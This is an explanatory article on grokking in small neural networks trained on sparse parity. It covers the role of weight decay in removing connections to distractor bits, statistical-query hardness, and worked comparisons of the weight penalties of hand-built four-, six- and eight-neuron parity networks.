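# Grokking on sparse parity and the removal of irrelevant connections by weight decay

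## What are grokking, sparse parity and weight decay?

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network fits its training examples early but starts getting new examples right only much later. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly makes small changes to those weights until the outputs match known answers. Researchers hold some examples back as a test set. Accuracy on the test set shows whether the network generalises, that is, whether its weights capture the rule behind the answers. In many training runs, training and test accuracy rise more or less together, but in grokking, test accuracy stays near chance until long after the network has fitted the training data. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and the rise in test accuracy.

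### The first report

Power, Burda and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to fill in missing entries in arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, where x/y is the whole number from 0 to 96 that, when multiplied by y, leaves a remainder of x after division by 97. (So 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1.) They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size or order, and trained the network on half of the table. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up.

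The result was surprising because people usually expect a network trained past its recommended stopping point to memorise its examples and get worse on new ones, as *Training Neural Networks to Grok* explains in Communications of the ACM. Some accounts date the discovery to 2021 because Power, Burda and colleagues presented an earlier version of *Grokking* at a workshop that year.

The delay depended strongly on the amount of training data. On a related task, multiplying permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network had about 25 to 30% of the multiplication table, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, the training and validation curves ran close together.

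Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. In the same paper, it more than halved the number of examples needed on the permutation task, compared with most of the other changes the group tried. A variant that pulled the weights back towards their starting values also helped, though less. But the group switched weight decay off for the famous division run, and allowed a million steps, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

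Researchers have not settled what happens during the delay. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) divide a typical run into a memorisation phase, a plateau and a generalisation phase. They see the plateau as the puzzle, because the training loss is already near zero and something else must explain the later improvement. In some explanations, weight decay slowly moves the network from one solution that fits the data to another with smaller weights. Others attribute the delay to the slow formation of useful internal features. In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Leon (2026) reviews these accounts, finds no unified one, and suggests that some of them may describe the same process at different levels.

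### Sparse parity

The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or an even number of 1s. In (n,k) sparse parity, the input is a string of n random bits and the label is the parity of k of them, with k much smaller than n. The positions of these k relevant bits are the same throughout the dataset, but the network is not given them. The remaining n − k distractor bits carry no information about the label. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used n = 40, k = 3 and 1,000 training examples, and similar settings are common.

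The literature writes the task in two codings. In 0/1 coding the label is 1 if the relevant bits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 if they contain an even number. In plus/minus 1 coding every input is +1 or −1 and the label is the product of the relevant inputs:

y = ∏ xᵢ, taken over the positions i in S,

where S is the hidden set of k positions. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, define the task by this product, and Merrill and colleagues follow them. The product is −1 exactly when an odd number of the relevant inputs are −1. The codings therefore agree once 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, a standard conversion that *A composition theorem for parity kill number* (2013) also adopts.

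For example, suppose the input is the eight bits 01101001 and the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 7. The relevant bits are 1, 1 and 0, which contain an even number of 1s, so the label is 0. In the ±1 coding, the input is (+1, −1, −1, +1, −1, +1, +1, −1), and the product of the relevant entries is (−1)(−1)(+1) = +1, which stands for the same label. Flipping position 7 gives three 1s and a product of −1, so the label changes to 1. Flipping position 3, a distractor, does not change the label.

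The task is hard because no relevant bit is informative alone. If position 2 holds a 1, positions 5 and 7 still have four equally likely combinations, two for each label. Knowing two of the three bits does not help either, because the label still depends on the third. Barak and colleagues state the general fact that, over all possible inputs, the parity of any wrong set of positions has zero correlation with the label. A guess with two of the three positions right therefore scores no better than a guess with none right. With n = 40 and k = 3, there are 9,880 possible sets of positions.

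Those correlations are zero over all inputs, but not in a finite sample. Among 1,000 random examples, a given distractor bit matches the label about 500 times, with a standard deviation of about 16. A network with enough weights can combine many of these chance correlations to get every training example right. This is a memorising solution, which fits the training examples but predicts new ones with only about 50% accuracy, the level of chance. A generalising solution computes the parity of the relevant bits, so it is also right on new inputs.

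### The network, by rows and by columns

The standard model has a single layer of hidden neurons between input and output:

f(x) = u · ReLU(Wx + b)

Here x is the list of n inputs, and W is a table of weights with one row for each of the p hidden neurons and one column for each input. Each neuron multiplies every input by the corresponding weight in its row, adds the results, and then adds its bias, a constant from the list b. ReLU then replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The output f(x) is the sum of the neurons' results, each multiplied by that neuron's output weight in the list u. With labels coded as plus or minus 1, the sign of f(x) is the predicted label.

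For example, suppose a neuron has weights (2, −1, 0, 0.5) and bias −1. For the input (+1, −1, +1, −1), the weighted sum is 2 + 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Adding the bias gives 1.5, which the neuron outputs. If the first input flips to −1, the total falls to −2.5 and the neuron outputs 0.

Merrill and colleagues gave their network 1,000 hidden neurons, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses a W of the same size, 1,000 by 40. Such a table has 40,000 entries, and one can read it in either direction:

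- A row of W holds all the incoming weights of one neuron. Deleting a row removes that neuron, together with its connections to relevant and distractor bits alike.
- A column of W holds all the weights that lead out of one input bit. Setting a column to zero cuts that bit off from every neuron and leaves the neurons in place.

A weight from a distractor bit to a hidden neuron is a spurious connection. It can help the network fit the training set, but it doesn't help on new inputs, and the generalising solution doesn't need it. When three of the forty bits are relevant, 37 columns, or 37,000 of the 40,000 weights, are spurious.

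Rows and columns can become sparse independently. A network might rely on six neurons that are each still connected to all forty bits, or it might keep a thousand neurons active with each connected only to the three relevant bits. Merrill and colleagues prune whole neurons, so they measure sparsity in rows. Claims about distractor bits are about columns, and a result about one does not by itself establish a result about the other.

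The coding of the bits also matters slightly. In 0/1 coding, a spurious connection affects the neuron only on inputs where its bit is 1, because a bit of 0 multiplies the weight by zero. In plus/minus 1 coding, the connection adds or subtracts its weight on every input.

### Loss and gradient descent

A small change in one weight usually leaves every prediction the same, so accuracy is a poor guide for adjusting weights. Training instead uses a loss, a number that is high when predictions are bad and that changes even when a weight changes slightly. Two losses are common on sparse parity, and both depend on the product y·f(x), where y is the correct label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the network's output. The product is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows as the output moves further from zero on the correct side.

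Merrill and colleagues use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which falls linearly as y·f(x) increases to 1 and is zero from there on. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When the logistic function turns a single output into a probability, cross-entropy equals log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). For a confident mistake with y·f(x) = −2, the hinge loss is 3 and cross-entropy is about 2.13. For a confident correct answer with y·f(x) = 3, the hinge loss is zero, but cross-entropy is still about 0.05.

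Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and each step moves every weight a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples; Merrill and colleagues used batches of 32 and a learning rate of 0.1. Full-batch training uses the whole training set every time.

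The choice of loss affects how the network can change after it has fitted its training data. Once every training example has y·f(x) above 1, the hinge loss has zero gradient and stops moving the weights. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the outputs away from zero, but its gradient shrinks. In both cases the training data eventually has little or no effect on the weights, so a weak, steady influence such as weight decay can begin to matter.

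### Weight decay

Weight decay is a pressure of this kind, towards small weights. One way to apply it is to add a penalty to the loss, multiplied by a strength λ. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, Σ|w|, and the L2 penalty to the sum of their squares, Σw². A single weight of 1 costs the same under L1 as ten weights of 0.1. Under L2 the ten small weights cost only a tenth as much, so L2 favours spreading a job over many weights. The penalties also differ in slope: L1 pulls on every non-zero weight equally hard, while L2 pulls in proportion to the weight's size and eases off as the weight shrinks. Below, weight decay without further qualification means the L2 form. (Merrill and colleagues print their penalty as λ‖θ‖₂, the length of the whole list of parameters without the square.)

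For plain gradient descent the L2 penalty amounts to a simple rule. If the penalty is (λ′/2)Σw², its slope at each weight is λ′w, and the update becomes

θ ← (1 − ηλ′)θ − η∇L(θ)

Each training step multiplies every weight by a factor slightly below one, then moves the weights down the slope of the original loss. This is why many people use "L2 regularisation" and "weight decay" as synonyms.

For Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, they are not synonyms. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the step by the typical size of that gradient. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam rescales its pull along with everything else, and weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than they should. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed to take the decay out of the gradient altogether, and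 named the resulting method AdamW. The version in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, performs two operations at each step, as PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* sets out:

θ ← θ − ηλθ

θ ← θ − η·m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The first line shrinks every weight by the same proportion, regardless of its gradients. The second is the ordinary Adam step, where m̂ and v̂ are the running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient (corrected for starting at zero) and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

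With PyTorch's default learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 0.01, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step and takes about 100,000 steps to fall to 37% of its original size. Power and colleagues used a weight decay of 1 in most of their experiments, which shortens this to about 1,000 steps at the same learning rate.

### The claim

In the interactive article *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (August 2023), Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a one-layer network with an L1 penalty on strings of thirty digits, three of them relevant. They proposed that the network generalises on this task as weight decay removes the spurious connections. In terms of W, the columns for the distractor bits shrink while those for the relevant bits remain, and test accuracy jumps when the last spurious weights disappear.

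The proposal is that the spurious weights vanish when test accuracy rises, and that weight decay causes the change. Recording the weights during training can confirm the timing. Confirming the cause requires other evidence, because AdamW's decay shrinks useful and useless weights at the same rate, and the division run that made grokking famous used no weight decay.

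## Why study grokking on a task whose answer is already known?

Pearce and colleagues first trained a network of 24 hidden neurons on modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by 67. As test accuracy rose, the weights developed periodic patterns, which suggested that the network had found some mathematical structure. It was hard to work out what that structure was and, at the same time, why training had moved the weights towards it. So they switched to sparse parity, where they knew the solution before training began, which is to use the relevant digits and ignore the rest. They then only had to explain why the network arrives at that solution, and why it does so late.

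### Why a network memorises first

Sparse parity is useful for studying grokking partly because networks often don't find the known answer immediately. The answer is hard to find because a nearly right set of positions predicts the label no better than a completely wrong one.

Suppose the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 7, and someone guesses 2, 5 and 9. With bits coded as ±1, the label is x₂x₅x₇ and the guess predicts x₂x₅x₉. Their product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The shared factors x₂ and x₅ each appear twice and cancel, leaving x₇x₉. This is the product of two independent coin flips, so the guess matches the label exactly half the time. The same holds for any two different sets, since at least one position is not shared.

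Fitting the training set without the rule is much easier. A 1,000-neuron network could normally fit 1,000 training strings even if all its incoming weights were frozen at their random starting values and training adjusted only the output weights. Each string produces 1,000 neuron outputs, and matching its label gives one linear equation in the 1,000 output weights. With 1,000 strings there are as many equations as unknowns, and such a system normally has a solution, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned parity. Merrill and colleagues train all 42,000 weights and biases, which gives the network far more capacity to memorise.

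*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) reduces this situation to a model simple enough to solve with equations. One input feature determines the label exactly but is very faint, and many random features are unrelated to the label. The random features match some training labels by chance, and the model uses those matches to fit the training data quickly while it learns the faint feature slowly. Sparse parity motivated the design, but this model receives the predictive feature as an input, whereas a network trained on parity also has to find it.

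Sparse parity does not guarantee a delay in generalisation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes full-batch runs on 20-bit strings with three relevant bits, in which the networks generalised without delay whether they had about 2,000 training examples or about 300.

### How much data the answer needs

Finding the hidden triple takes very little data. Singling out one of the 9,880 possible triples takes log₂ 9,880, or about 13.3, bits of information. Each label supplies at most one bit, so no method can always identify the right triple from fewer than 14 examples.

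A few more are enough. A wrong triple predicts a random example's label correctly half the time, so it survives m examples with probability 1/2ᵐ. The expected number of wrong triples that fit all m examples is

9,879 / 2ᵐ

which is about 0.6 for 14 examples, under 0.01 for 20 and about one in 100,000 for 30. A program that checks every triple against thirty examples would find the answer almost instantly.

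The usual training set of 1,000 examples is thus far larger than necessary to identify the correct triple, if only triples are considered. Merrill and colleagues find it mysterious that the network learns the correct behaviour "without any disambiguating evidence from the data". That is fair if we consider every function the network can represent, because many of them fit the training set but differ on other inputs. The data give no reason to prefer a triple over a memorising solution that fits equally well, so the preference must come from something in the training method. The candidate at issue here is weight decay.

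### How much computation the answer needs

As the number of relevant bits increases, the amount of search required grows much faster than the amount of data required. If ten of the forty bits are relevant instead of three, the number of possible sets rises from 9,880 to about 848 million, while the information needed to identify the correct set rises only from 13.3 to 29.7 bits.

Computer scientists have proved that a large family of algorithms cannot avoid this search. The proof uses the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s to design algorithms that tolerate noisy data. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the theory. An algorithm in this model receives approximate averages and never sees individual examples. For each query, it submits a tolerance τ and a function q(x, y) of the input and label, with values between −1 and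 1, and receives some number within τ of the function's true average over all inputs.

For parity on uniformly random inputs, the lower bound follows in a few steps:

1. Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y·h(x). The average of the first part is the same whatever the hidden set is, so only the correlation between h and the label can reveal anything.
2. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other. It follows that the squares of h's correlations with all of them add up to at most 1, and so h can have a correlation larger than τ with at most 1/τ² of them.
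3. For every other set, zero is an acceptable reply about the correlation. If the reply is zero, the algorithm can rule out at most 1/τ² sets.
4. To rule out all the wrong sets it may therefore need about C(n,k)·τ² queries, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

For fixed k, C(n,k) grows in proportion to nᵏ. Barak and colleagues write the result as T/τ² ≥ Ω(nᵏ), where T is the number of queries, τ is the tolerance, and Ω means "at least a constant times". With n = 40, k = 3 and a tolerance of 0.1, each reply of zero eliminates at most 100 triples, so the worst case takes at least 99 queries. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries, but each one needs more examples, about 1/τ², to estimate an average to within τ. At a tolerance of 0.01, the bound no longer requires more than one query, but answering it takes around 10,000 examples. The result describes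 how the difficulty grows with n and does not show that the 40-bit task is hard in absolute terms.

The bound also doesn't contradict the count of thirty examples. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out that bounds of this type limit an algorithm's running time, not the number of examples it needs.

### Algorithms outside the bound

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, is not subject to the bound when the labels contain no errors. In 0/1 coding, give each position an unknown that is 1 if the position is relevant and 0 if not. The label is then 1 if the sum of the unknowns at the positions where the string has a 1 is odd, and 0 if it is even. Each example is one linear equation in 40 unknowns, so slightly more than 40 random examples will almost always determine them all. The running time grows as n³ whatever k is. For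 three relevant bits that is no better than trying every triple, but for ten it is far faster than trying every set of ten.

The method works because it combines individual examples exactly, which an algorithm restricted to averages cannot do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats parity as the standard example of a problem that separates the two kinds of algorithm. But a single wrong label corrupts every equation it enters, and the best-known method for noisy parity, from *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, takes only slightly less than exponential time. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient method exists.

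Gradient descent resembles a statistical-query algorithm because a gradient is an average over examples, but whether the bound applies depends on how precisely the computer calculates that average. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that stochastic gradient descent is no more powerful than statistical queries when the rounding is coarse relative to the batch size. With rounding finer than 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, gradient descent on a specially built network can imitate any algorithm that reads individual examples. For full-batch training, the threshold is 1/(8m), where m is the size of the training set.

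The threshold is 1/256 for batches of 32 and 1/8,000 for a full batch of 1,000. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is thousands of times finer than either, so the bound does not strictly cover typical grokking runs. It is still a reasonable guide to them, because the networks in the proof are purpose-built and there is no sign that ordinary training carries out Gaussian elimination. Barak and colleagues trained standard networks on parity with up to 49% of the labels flipped at random, and the networks still learned the relevant bits, although Gaussian elimination would fail on such data.

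Gradient methods can also come close to the limit. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) finds that when stochastic gradient descent uses only the signs of the gradients, the number of examples it needs matches a related lower bound of nᵏ⁻¹.

### What a known answer makes measurable

A researcher who knows the relevant positions can add up the weights in the relevant columns and in the distractor columns at every training step, and plot the two totals next to test accuracy. Modular addition doesn't allow this comparison, because both input numbers always matter. The researcher can also test the network's behaviour by flipping one distractor bit in a new string and checking whether the prediction changes. In a fully generalising network it never does, so the share of flips that change the prediction directly measures how much the network still relies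 on irrelevant input.

Researchers can also write a correct network by hand and compare it with the trained one. Merrill and colleagues did this for three-bit parity and compared the number of neurons. Comparing individual weights is less useful because two networks can have very different weights and compute the same thing. For example, the output stays the same if the neurons are reordered, or if a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its output weight is halved. Parity may also have an unusually wide range of solutions. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) offers the untested hypothesis that parity's generalising solutions vary widely in overall weight size, while modular addition has nearly a single one.

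Fresh test data is practically unlimited. There are about 1.1 trillion strings of forty bits, and their labels are easy to compute, whereas a division table modulo 97 has only 9,312 entries and training uses half of them. Merrill and colleagues nevertheless tested on only 100 strings, so the measured accuracy of a network at chance has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Barak and colleagues used 8,192 strings in their main experiments, which reduces it to about half a point. With the larger set, researchers could detect a departure from chance much earlier.

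Finally, experimenters can independently vary the length of the string, the number of relevant bits and the size of the training set. Leon considers the first two especially valuable because the input can be large while the rule stays small. Adding ten irrelevant bits gives the network more inputs it can use to memorise the training examples but doesn't change the correct computation.

### What the task leaves out

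Pearce and colleagues call their version of the task "somewhat contrived". Its inputs are independent coin flips, while features in real data are usually correlated with each other and individually carry some information about the label. This makes a large difference to learning. Barak and colleagues describe work by other researchers showing that networks learn parity efficiently when the inputs are not uniform, for instance when the relevant bits always share the same value. If there are three such bits, any one of them determines the label.

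Parity also has one rule with no exceptions. Anything a network memorises about the distractors is useless on new strings, so removing it can only help. Most real tasks combine general rules with facts that must be memorised individually, such as irregular verbs, and weight decay can do harm by removing those facts. Success on parity is therefore weak evidence that weight decay will help on tasks that require memorisation.

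Parity also has no intermediate rule that gets some of the answers right. On modular addition, Merrill and colleagues found test accuracy above chance before grokking, at about the level a network would reach by learning that a + b equals b + a and recalling the swapped pair from the training set. Without such a rule, test accuracy on parity can stay flat for a long time and then rise sharply even if the weights are changing gradually throughout.

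Test accuracy can fall between 50% and 100% because leftover noise from the distractors interferes with a correct signal. In Gning and Dohmatob's simplified model, test accuracy depends only on the ratio of the predictive feature's strength to the total size of the weights on the random features. A ratio of 0.1 gives 54% accuracy, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. Shrinking the irrelevant weights therefore raises accuracy even if the useful signal does not grow.

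Measurements that work well on parity may be less informative on other tasks. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapted several quantities that change before test performance improves on sparse parity or modular addition to a task where the network judges whether two whole numbers are both odd or both even, rather than one of each. One quantity began to improve only about 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before the test loss did. Another levelled off early in training, and a third changed at about the same time as the test loss, too late to give any warning.

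## What does a network that solves three-bit parity look like inside?

A network that computes three-bit parity has to respond to combinations of the relevant bits, because no single bit carries any information about the label. In an appendix, Merrill and colleagues describe three such networks, with eight, six and four hidden neurons. All three have the form f(x) = u · ReLU(Wx + b) and use ±1 coding, so if the relevant bits come first, the label is x₁x₂x₃. They also give every distractor bit a weight of zero, so with 40 inputs, 37 of the 40 columns of W are all zeros. The networks differ only in how they use the other three columns.

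### Eight neurons: one per pattern

Three bits can form eight patterns, and the largest network has one neuron for each. Merrill and colleagues describe each neuron as an AND gate, which is active only if all three bits match its pattern. They don't give weights, but this choice works:

h = ReLU(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ − 1)

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the signs in the neuron's pattern. If all three bits match, the weighted sum is 3 and the neuron outputs 2. One mismatch lowers the sum to 1, which the bias cancels, and further mismatches make the total negative. So exactly one neuron is active for any string. Its output weight is +½ if its pattern has label +1 and −½ if its pattern has label −1, so the network's output equals the label.

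When the relevant bits are (−1, +1, −1), the label is +1. The neuron for that pattern receives 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 and contributes ½ × 2 = 1. The neuron for (−1, +1, +1) receives 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 and contributes nothing.

This network is a lookup table with eight entries. It still generalises, because every new forty-bit string has one of the same eight patterns in the three relevant positions. The design extends to any number of relevant bits, but k relevant bits require 2ᵏ neurons, which is 1,024 for ten bits.

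### Six neurons: broad neurons with corrections

The six-neuron network saves two neurons by letting some of them cover more than one pattern. Half of the network handles strings with x₃ = +1, where the label is simply x₁x₂. It has three neurons:

- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + 10x₃ − 9), with output weight −1
- ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2), with output weight +10
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), with output weight +10

The coefficient of 10 in the top line works as a switch. When x₃ = −1, the total is at most −17 and the neuron is off. When x₃ = +1, the 10 and the −9 sum to 1, so the neuron computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). This is 1 for the two patterns with label −1, where exactly one of the two bits is −1. But it is 3 when both bits are −1, where the label is +1. The neuron in the middle line, which responds only to (−1, −1, +1), corrects this by adding 10, for a total of 7. The neuron in the bottom line responds only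 to (+1, +1, +1) and outputs 10.

Three more neurons do the same for x₃ = −1. The full network outputs −1 on the four patterns with label −1 and 7 or 10 on the other four, so the sign of its output always matches the label.

### Four neurons: counting

An anonymous reviewer supplied the smallest network. It relies on the fact that parity depends only on how many of the relevant bits are −1, so the network needs only their sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃. The four neurons are

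h₁ = 1, h₂ = ReLU(X − 1), h₃ = ReLU(X + 1), h₄ = ReLU(−X − 1)

and the output is h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ − h₄. Since X can take only four values, a short table checks every case.

| X | Bits equal to −1 | Label | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| −1 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 3 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 + 4 − 4 = 1 |

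As X increases, the output has to zigzag between −1 and +1, and the ReLU neurons provide the bends. The constant h₁ is an ordinary neuron with no incoming weights and a bias of 1. The model needs it because it has no output bias. A model with an output bias can set that bias to 1 and use three neurons. *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds* (2026) shows more generally that N hidden neurons are enough for the parity of N bits.

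A network without an output bias can compute the parity of k relevant bits with k + 1 neurons, so 11 neurons are enough for ten bits, instead of 1,024. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) call this result folklore in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*.

Training won't necessarily find a small network just because one exists. Shoshani and Shamir prove that when there are many relevant bits, a noisy version of gradient descent makes almost no progress from a standard random start unless it runs for exponentially many steps. Three bits are far too few for that theorem to apply, but the networks that Merrill and colleagues trained still all kept six or eight active neurons rather than four.

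### What the networks cost under weight decay

Weight decay favours small weights, so the next question is which of these networks has the smallest. Merrill and colleagues do not make this comparison. The weight sizes that follow are this report's own calculations, rechecked against the weights above.

To compare networks fairly, we require each one to produce an output of the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 on every string. Otherwise, any network could have tiny weights by producing tiny outputs. The hinge loss also reaches zero at a magnitude of 1. The penalty covers biases as well as weights, as in the experiments of Merrill and colleagues.

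Each neuron must also be balanced, because rescaling its incoming weights and bias against its output weight changes the penalty but not the predictions. For example, a neuron from the eight-neuron network has three weights and a bias of size 1 and an output weight of size ½, so its squares add up to 4 + ¼ = 4.25. Halving the incoming numbers and doubling the output weight gives 1 + 1 = 2. No other scaling gives less. In general, if A is the length of the incoming list (the square root of its sum of squares, bias included) and B is the size of the output weight, the lowest possible sum of squares is

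2AB

Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, use the same rescaling for networks with a single input. A network at the minimum of the penalised loss must be balanced, since otherwise rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the predictions. Before rescaling, the squared weights sum to 34 in the eight-neuron network and 20 in the four-neuron network, but after rescaling the eight-neuron network has the smaller sum.

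For absolute weights, the corresponding minimum is 2√(A₁B), where A₁ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights and bias. Adding up the neurons gives these totals:

| Network | Squared weights (L2) | Absolute weights (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons, one per pattern | 16 | 22.6 |
| 6 neurons, as written | 265.8 | 74.9 |
| 4 neurons, using the sum X | 18 | 15.7 |

The square root in Merrill and colleagues' penalty leaves the L2 ranking unchanged.

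The six-neuron network has a high weight penalty mainly because it uses convenient round numbers. Its four output weights of 10 account for about 212 of the 266. The same design works with coefficients of 1.5 instead of 10 and biases of −0.5 and −1 instead of −9 and −2. The output weights can then shrink to 2 for the two neurons that correct an error and to ½ for the other two. This reduces the penalty to about 28.5 in squared weights and 25.0 in absolute weights.

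### Does L2 prefer eight neurons to four?

In the table, L2 weight decay seems to favour the eight-neuron network and L1 the four-neuron one. The L1 difference is large, but the L2 difference is only 2, all of it from the constant neuron h₁. The other three neurons of the four-neuron network have a combined L2 penalty of 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, the same as the whole eight-neuron network. If the penalty left out the biases, h₁ would add almost nothing to it, because a large bias could produce the same constant with a tiny output weight. Both networks would then have an L2 penalty of about 13.9.

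A network can also avoid the constant neuron. We can start from the eight-neuron network and add the neuron ReLU(X + 1) with output weight −½. On each of the three patterns with a single −1, the new neuron outputs 2 and contributes −1, the correct label, so we can remove the three neurons for those patterns. On (+1, +1, +1) it outputs 4 and contributes −2. Raising the output weight of the neuron for (+1, +1, +1) from ½ to 3/2 corrects this, because that neuron then contributes 3 and the total is 1. The resulting network has six neurons and still outputs exactly the label.

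The same merger works from the other end, with ReLU(−X + 1) replacing the three neurons for patterns with two −1s. This leaves four neurons, all of which depend only on X:

f = 1.5·ReLU(X − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(X + 1) − 1.5·ReLU(−X − 1) + 0.5·ReLU(−X + 1)

At X = 3 this gives 3 − 2 = 1, at X = 1 it gives −1, at X = −1 it gives 1, and at X = −3 it gives −3 + 2 = −1.

Neither merger changes the L2 penalty. Every neuron involved has three incoming weights and a bias, all of size 1, so A is always 2 and the total penalty is four times the sum of the absolute output weights. Each merger removes three output weights of ½, adds one of ½ and raises another by 1, so the sum stays at 4 and the penalty is 16 with eight, six or four neurons. The L1 penalty falls at each merger, from 22.6 to 19.0 to 15.5.

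Merging neurons lowers the total L1 penalty because a neuron's balanced penalty grows with the square root of its output weight. Two of these neurons with output weights of ½ have a combined penalty of 5.7, while one with an output weight of 1 has a penalty of 4. Under L2, the total is 4 in both cases. This fits an observation by Pearce and colleagues, who used L1 for their main runs and noted that L2 leads to redundant neurons on this task.

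A more general theory underlies the difference. For a network with one input, and leaving biases aside, balancing turns the L2 penalty into a sum of |wu| over the neurons, where w is the incoming weight and u is the output weight, and turns the L1 penalty into a sum of |wu|^½. *Global Minimizers of ℓᵖ-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) studies sums of |wu|ᵖ for exponents p up to 1. Networks that fit the data with the smallest sum can have arbitrarily many neurons when p = 1, but when p is small enough, such a network also has the fewest neurons that can fit the data. How small p must be depends on the data, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that L1, with its exponent of ½, always selects the smallest parity network.

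Whether the penalty includes the biases can also affect how many neurons the network with the smallest penalty has. For networks with one input, Boursier and Flammarion show that penalising the biases makes the function that fits the data with the smallest penalty unique, and under some conditions on the data this function has as few bends as possible. Without that penalty, functions with infinitely many bends can tie for the smallest penalty. This uniqueness does not simply carry over to the weights on three-bit parity, where the penalty includes the biases but the three-way tie at 16 still leaves the number of neurons undetermined.

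All these figures are for ±1 coding. In 0/1 coding the same functions need different weights and biases, so their penalties differ. The figures also compare only particular constructions, so they do not prove which network has the smallest penalty of either kind.

### More relevant bits

The ranking also changes with the number of relevant bits. For four bits, the network with one neuron per pattern needs 16 neurons, and its squared weights sum to 45.3. A five-neuron network that uses only the sum of the bits has a total of 32.6.

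But a network that uses only the sum of the bits doesn't minimize the weight penalty either. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022) prove this for parity on d bits, when d is large, in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the ℛ-norm inductive bias*. The ℛ-norm is closely related to the L2 weight decay penalty but doesn't count biases. If a network depends on a single weighted sum of the bits, its ℛ-norm must grow at least in proportion to d^1.5. The best networks combine many different weighted sums, and their ℛ-norm grows only in proportion to d.

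Their construction averages many partial solutions, as a four-bit version shows. Each of the 16 sign patterns s has a bump, a function that equals 1 when s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + s₃x₃ + s₄x₄ is zero and 0 at its other possible values. The sum is zero when the string matches s in exactly two bits. The string then differs from s in the other two, so both have the same parity. Each string matches 6 of the 16 patterns in exactly two bits, so the label is the sum of all the bumps, each multiplied by the parity of its pattern, divided by 6. Opposite patterns share a bump, so the network needs only 8 bumps of three neurons each, or 24 neurons. Its squared weights and biases sum to about 25.8.

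Of these networks for four bits, the one with the most neurons has the lowest L2 penalty, and the one with the fewest has the second lowest. Ardeshir and colleagues' theorem is about growth rates and does not determine the ranking for three bits, where the eight-neuron network and the merged four-neuron network have the same penalty.

### A family of solutions

There are infinitely many generalising solutions. For instance, placing the eight-neuron network and the merged four-neuron network side by side and halving all their output weights gives a twelve-neuron network that computes the same parity and, after balancing, still has an L2 penalty of 16. The solutions described here all ignore the same inputs, so the same columns of the weight table W are empty in each, but the number of rows in use varies.

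Counting neurons is therefore a weak way to identify what a trained network computes. Merrill and colleagues speculate that their trained networks use something like disjunctive normal form, a logical formula that lists the patterns with label +1 and joins them with "or". Their evidence is that the numbers of active neurons match their eight- and six-neuron constructions. But the six-neuron network from the single merger also matches the count, and it has a different internal structure and a far lower L2 penalty than the six-neuron network in the appendix. Telling them apart would require looking at the weights of individual neurons.

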